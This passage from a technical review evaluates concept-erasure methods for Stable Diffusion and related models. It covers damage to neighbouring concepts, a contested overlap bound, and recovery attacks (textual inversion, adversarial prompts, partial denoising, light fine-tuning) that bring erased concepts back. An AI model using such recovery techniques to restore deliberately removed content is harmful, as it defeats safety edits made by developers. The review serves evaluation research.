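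Nishi and colleagues attribute this fragility to superposition, but they did not test this by varying the amount of superposition. Their results apply most directly to unlearning methods that train a model to give wrong answers. For those methods, the choice of wrong answer may matter as much as the choice of target, because a wrong answer close to the truth should require a smaller change to the model.

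## Neighbour damage and hidden concepts in erased diffusion models

Damage to neighbours is easy to see in an image model because an evaluator can prompt the edited model for a donkey and look at the picture. Wang and colleagues used this test on thirteen methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also argue that no method can avoid the damage entirely when concepts overlap inside the model.

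### How much of a concept its neighbours cover

Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a region of activation space, made up of the activations from every prompt whose picture contains the concept. They widen each region to include all points within a radius ρ of it. The target's overlap coefficient is then

κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy / volume of the target's region

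If κ is 0, the target's region is separate from all the others. If κ is 1, other concepts cover it completely.

These volumes are impractical to compute in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate κ by counting. They run 50 prompts for the target, then the same prompts with a neighbour's name in its place, and record an average cross-attention activation from the middle of the U-Net. Their estimate is the share of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within a set radius, which is the median cosine distance between pairs of the target's activations.

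| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

Having more neighbours doesn't necessarily raise κ. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse activations, and adding the other six neighbours raises this only to 81%.

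The estimates are best treated as rough, because some of the figures do not fit the method as described. A share of 50 activations should be a multiple of 0.02, but only one of the five values, bear's, is. Castle's value is reported to stay at 0.27 under a stricter rule that leaves it with one neighbour, yet none of its neighbours covers more than 12% of its activations.

### Thirteen methods and two kinds of damage

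For each edited model, Wang and colleagues generated pictures from prompts that named the target, hinted at it without naming it, named a neighbour or named a control such as cactus. A classifier assigned each picture to one of 65 concepts.

Erasure is measured on pictures generated from prompts that name the target, and is the share in which the classifier does not detect it. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on a neighbour after the edit divided by its accuracy before, averaged over the neighbours. If it recognised 60 of 100 ponies before and 45 after, the score for pony is 75%. Control preservation is the same calculation for the controls. Control preservation minus neighbour preservation measures how much more the edit damaged the neighbours than the controls.

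The table gives percentages averaged over the five targets, except that SAeUron's results leave out castle.

| Method | What it changes | Erasure | Neighbours | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Weights, by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
| SEOT | Text embeddings during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 | 13.6 |
| ESD | Weights, by fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 16.4 |
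| TRUST | Selected weights, by fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| EDiff | Weights, by fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 | 22.4 |
| CPE | Small added modules | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 | 27.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights, by training against hostile prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 | 27.9 |
| SAFREE | Text embeddings during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 21.0 |
| SAeUron | Sparse features during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 | 30.2 |
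| SLD | Denoising steps during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 | 30.3 |
| SalUn | Selected weights, by fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 | 31.8 |
| RECE | Weights, by repeated formula | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | Weights, by training against hostile prompts | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

STEREO's erasure figure is the average of its five separate scores. The paper's own summary gives 99.8, which those scores do not support.

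UCE lost about 11% of the neighbours and almost none of the controls, so its damage was almost entirely to neighbours. The standard deviation across targets is 25 points, which suggests that it badly damaged the neighbours of one target and spared the rest. STEREO lost 82% of the neighbours and 29% of the controls, so it did both neighbour-selective and general damage. The general damage varied widely by target. After STEREO erased castle, the model kept 96% of the controls but only 32% of the neighbours. After it erased horse, the model kept 27% of the controls and 15% of the neighbours. The difference for horse is only 12 points because both scores are low, so a small difference is reassuring only when both scores are high.

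No method averages both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbour preservation. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods can only trade one for the other. But much of the damage was avoidable, because RECE and SLD erased the target at least as thoroughly as STEREO, even on prompts that only hinted at it, and preserved more than three times as many neighbours.

Some individual results exceed both thresholds, including those of SEOT and AdvUnlearn for castle and of ESD for snake, one of five extra targets, where κ was 0.37. There may be others, because Wang and colleagues give separate results on the main targets for only seven of the methods.

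### When losing a neighbour is part of the job

Puppies, labradors and beagles are dogs. A model trained without any pictures of dogs would presumably score close to zero on all five of dog's neighbours, much like the 1.8% that STEREO left. Neighbour preservation counts this as almost total damage, but it may be what a thorough erasure should do. The erasure score has the opposite problem, because if a prompt for a dog produces a beagle, the classifier can choose "beagle" from its list and the picture then counts as a successful erasure.

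Castle is a fairer test, since a cathedral is not a kind of castle. STEREO's 32% on castle is good evidence of real collateral damage, as are the visibly worse images of donkeys and zebras after it erased horse.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) sets a different boundary between what an edit should remove and what it should keep. In its benchmark, EraseBench, an edit that erases "cat" should also remove "kitten" and "tabby", which count as other names for a cat, but should keep tigers and cheetahs. The benchmark has more than 100 concepts and covers several kinds of neighbour, including artists with similar styles and words that people often pair, such as sun and moon. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognised the concept named in the prompt. The first three columns of figures come from the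 test on visually similar objects. MACE and Receler are fine-tuning methods that confine the edit to small added modules.

| Method | Target | Other names for it | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
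| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE again does the least damage and erases the least. The other four methods lose about 20 points on similar objects, and this time those objects are clearly distinct from the target. The losses are larger for styles, with AdvUnlearn and Receler losing over 40 points on similar artists. The sun and the moon, in the last column, don't look alike, so damage can evidently spread through association as well as visual similarity. An evaluator who picks only lookalikes as neighbours will miss some of it.

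These columns have no unrelated controls, so they can't show whether the damage mainly affected neighbours or was general. Amara and colleagues report that Receler and MACE often produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, which suggests that some of the damage was general.

The choice of controls also matters, because a set made up entirely of easy objects could hide general damage. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, damaged closely related concepts but left unrelated ones unaffected, except for bell cotes and oboes. The original model had drawn those two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. A slight general disturbance may be enough to spoil a concept that the model draws unreliably, while leaving one it draws reliably, such as a cactus, unharmed.

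### A limit on how little can change

Wang and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that thorough erasure must also disturb other concepts. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be the limit the developer sets on how far activations for non-target prompts may move on average. They assume that moving an activation by a distance *m* changes the probability of drawing the target by at most L × *m*. The argument has three steps:

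1. A prompt that always drew the target now draws it with probability ε at most, so its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. At least a share κ of non-target prompts have activations in the region of overlap, and these must move at least as far.
3. Even if no other activation moves, the average movement is at least κ times that distance.

Therefore

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174. With ε = 0.05, target activations have to move by at least 5.5, and activations for non-target prompts have to move by an average of at least 4.9 when the target is dog and 1.5 when it is castle.

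The second step is the weak one, because two activations within a radius of each other need not move together. For example, an edit could move the activation for "horse" exactly onto the activation for "donkey" and leave the donkey activation where it was. The model would then draw a donkey when asked for a horse. The assumption about L allows this, because if donkey prompts never produced horses, the two activations must already have been at least 1/L apart.

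Wang and colleagues justify the step by continuity, meaning that nearby activations should move by similar amounts. But continuity guarantees this only for activations close enough together, and nothing ensures that ρ is close enough. The assumption about L does force a neighbour to move if it lies within (1 − ε)/L of a target activation, and it also implies that such a neighbour's prompt was already producing the target more often than ε allows. The argument therefore establishes the limit for puppies, which are dogs, but not for donkeys.

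The second step also assumes that at least a share κ of non-target prompts falls in the overlap, which Wang and colleagues call mass-volume regularity. But κ is a share of the target's region, not of the prompts. The average in the theorem gives every non-target concept equal weight. In the classifier's list of 65 concepts, seven of the 64 besides horse are its neighbours. If every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap and no others did, the share would be 11%, far below 81%. Averaging over neighbours alone would make the assumption more plausible, but someone would still have to measure what share of the neighbours' activations lies near the target.

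The estimate of L is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues obtained it by varying prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares that model with the edited one.

### Movement is not the same as damage

Even if the limit held exactly, it would limit only drift, which can be large without doing damage. Wang and colleagues measured both drift and damage, and the two often disagree:

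| Target | Method | Average movement of neighbours | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog | STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle | ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| Castle | STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

For dog, the two methods moved the neighbours about equally far, yet one spared them and the other destroyed them. For castle, the method that moved them further did less harm. (These distances come from a later layer and a different way of combining activations, so they are not comparable with the 5.5 above.)

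How well κ predicts damage depends on the method. Across the five main targets, neighbour preservation fell with every increase in κ for STEREO and AdvUnlearn. ESD showed almost no relation, and its best result was for dog, which has the highest κ. On the five extra targets, average preservation over four methods fell steadily as κ rose from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of target, since switching from ESD to STEREO lowered preservation by more than 50 points on every one of these extra targets.

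Wang and colleagues offer a more direct test. If STEREO operated exactly at the limit, the value of L calculated from its results should be the same for every target. Their values are nearly the same, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, but they took κ from the middle of the U-Net and the movement from a later layer. When κ is also taken from that later layer, where they report 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, L ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

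κ itself varies with where and when one measures it. For castle it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. Over the course of generation it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 10, castle is hardly different from cat, at 0.81. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, castle has a κ of 0.72. The ranking of the targets is more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between the middle layer and each of the others. κ may therefore help to decide which targets need the most careful checking, but no particular value marks a target as safe to erase.

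On the newer image model FLUX, the estimate is near 1 even for unrelated concepts such as airplane and teapot, so it is not useful there. However, ESD left only 36% to 41% of neighbours on FLUX, compared with 95% to 99% of controls, for the three targets tested. This is a clearer case of neighbour-selective damage than ESD showed on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Steering away or destroying

Neighbour scores say nothing about whether the target survives inside the model. Lu and colleagues tested this for seven methods, with ten objects and three artistic styles as targets. If an edit only steers generation away from the target, then a different route should bring the target back. If the edit has destroyed the ability to draw it, no route should work. They tried several routes:

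- Textual inversion keeps the edited model fixed and searches for a new word vector that makes it reproduce 100 pictures of the target.
- An adversarial attack searches for words to add to the prompt.
- Completion lets the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, then has the edited model finish the picture.
- The noise test adds extra noise after each step, so that generation wanders more widely. It tries 24 settings and keeps the picture closest to the target.
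- Inpainting blanks out the centre of a picture of the target and has the edited model fill it in.

The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the target. The last row gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. A task vector edit fine-tunes the model to draw the target more, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. ESD-x and ESD-u are the cross-attention and U-Net versions of ESD.

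| Test | Gradient ascent | Task vector | STEREO | RECE | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Textual inversion | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial attack | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Completion from step 5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Completion from step 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
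| Extra noise | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Unrelated concepts | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

All seven edits look successful when tested with an ordinary prompt. The other tests recover almost nothing of the target after gradient ascent, but they all recover it after UCE and both versions of ESD, which suggests that these edits only suppress the target.

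The test results differ most for RECE and STEREO. RECE resists the adversarial attack nearly as well as gradient ascent, but textual inversion recovers the target in 58% of pictures. STEREO resists every test except completion from step 10. Relying on any one of these tests could have led to the wrong conclusion about at least one method.

The inpainting test adds little evidence, because the classifier scored the whole picture and only about a fifth of it had been blanked out. The classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of pictures for every erasure method, compared with 78% for the original model, and much of that recognition must come from the part left intact. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. The task vector edit scored 25.9, close to UCE (26.9) and well above STEREO (22.7), although it had done much better than UCE on the other tests.

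Lu and colleagues also looked at what replaced the target as each edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as one might expect if generation is still directed toward the target but can only reach something nearby, while ESD produced varied pictures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that steering can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

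The last row of the table shows that the methods that best resist recovery also do worst on unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the model draws unrelated things correctly 52% of the time, compared with 75% after UCE. A model with that much general damage might fail to redraw the target for the same reason that it fails to draw a church. One could check this by running the recovery tests on concepts that nobody erased. If textual inversion can't bring back a church either, its failure on the target is not evidence of removal.

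The final version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier, trained on partly denoised images, guides each denoising step towards the erased concept. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept in models that had passed other tests, and conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from the concept without eliminating it.

Changing the weights slightly gives a similar result. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned models from which UCE or ESD had erased a concept, either with DreamBooth, which ties a new word to a few example pictures, or by running ESD's training in reverse. Light fine-tuning often brought the concept back with good visual quality.

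Three methods appear under the same name in both the thirteen-method comparison and the recovery tests, although the targets and some settings differ. UCE mostly suppresses the target and does little harm to neighbours. Researchers have recovered little of the target after STEREO, but STEREO damages neighbours heavily. RECE seems to have the disadvantages of both, since it lost 44% of the neighbours in one study and left the target recoverable in the other. Heavy damage to neighbours therefore does not guarantee that the target is gone.

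### Without a retrained model

Most of these tests have counterparts for language models. Light fine-tuning is the same test as relearning, and finishing a half-made picture resembles giving a language model the start of an answer. However, none of the studies of erased image models described here includes a retrained model for comparison.

This weakens the recovery results. Textual inversion and DreamBooth are designed to make models draw things from a few examples, including things they have never seen. A half-finished image from the original model already contains a rough outline of the target, and classifier guidance also supplies information about it. As with SAE-Audit, a model that had never seen the target might therefore pass some of these tests. The large differences between methods are still informative, but no one knows what score would count as removal.

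Prompts that only hint at the target avoid this difficulty. A prompt about a jockey at a racetrack gives the model no picture of a horse to copy, and a model never trained on images of horses could hardly draw one. After ESD erased "horse", 33.5% of pictures from such prompts still showed a horse, compared with 75.5% before the edit. The remaining horses are strong evidence of suppression. Similarly, *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a model edited to erase Van Gogh's style that still imitated it when asked for a painting of a starry night. An edit can also miss more specific names. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an edit that erased "car" but not "red car", while erasing "red car" affected red buses. If prompts that hint at the target fail to produce it, however, the edit may only have removed the association between the racetrack and the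 horse.

The evidence that overlap causes damage is also weaker than in the experiment on six language models. That experiment varied the separation of a single subject, biology, while Wang and colleagues compare different concepts within one model. Dogs differ from castles in many ways besides κ, including how many of their neighbours are just other names for the target.

A small diffusion model trained on a few dozen labelled classes would help with both problems, because retraining it without one class would take little compute. Textual inversion on the retrained copy would show how much of a recovery rate like UCE's 71% comes from knowledge that the edit left behind. The copy's images of neighbouring classes would show how much loss even a perfect erasure causes.
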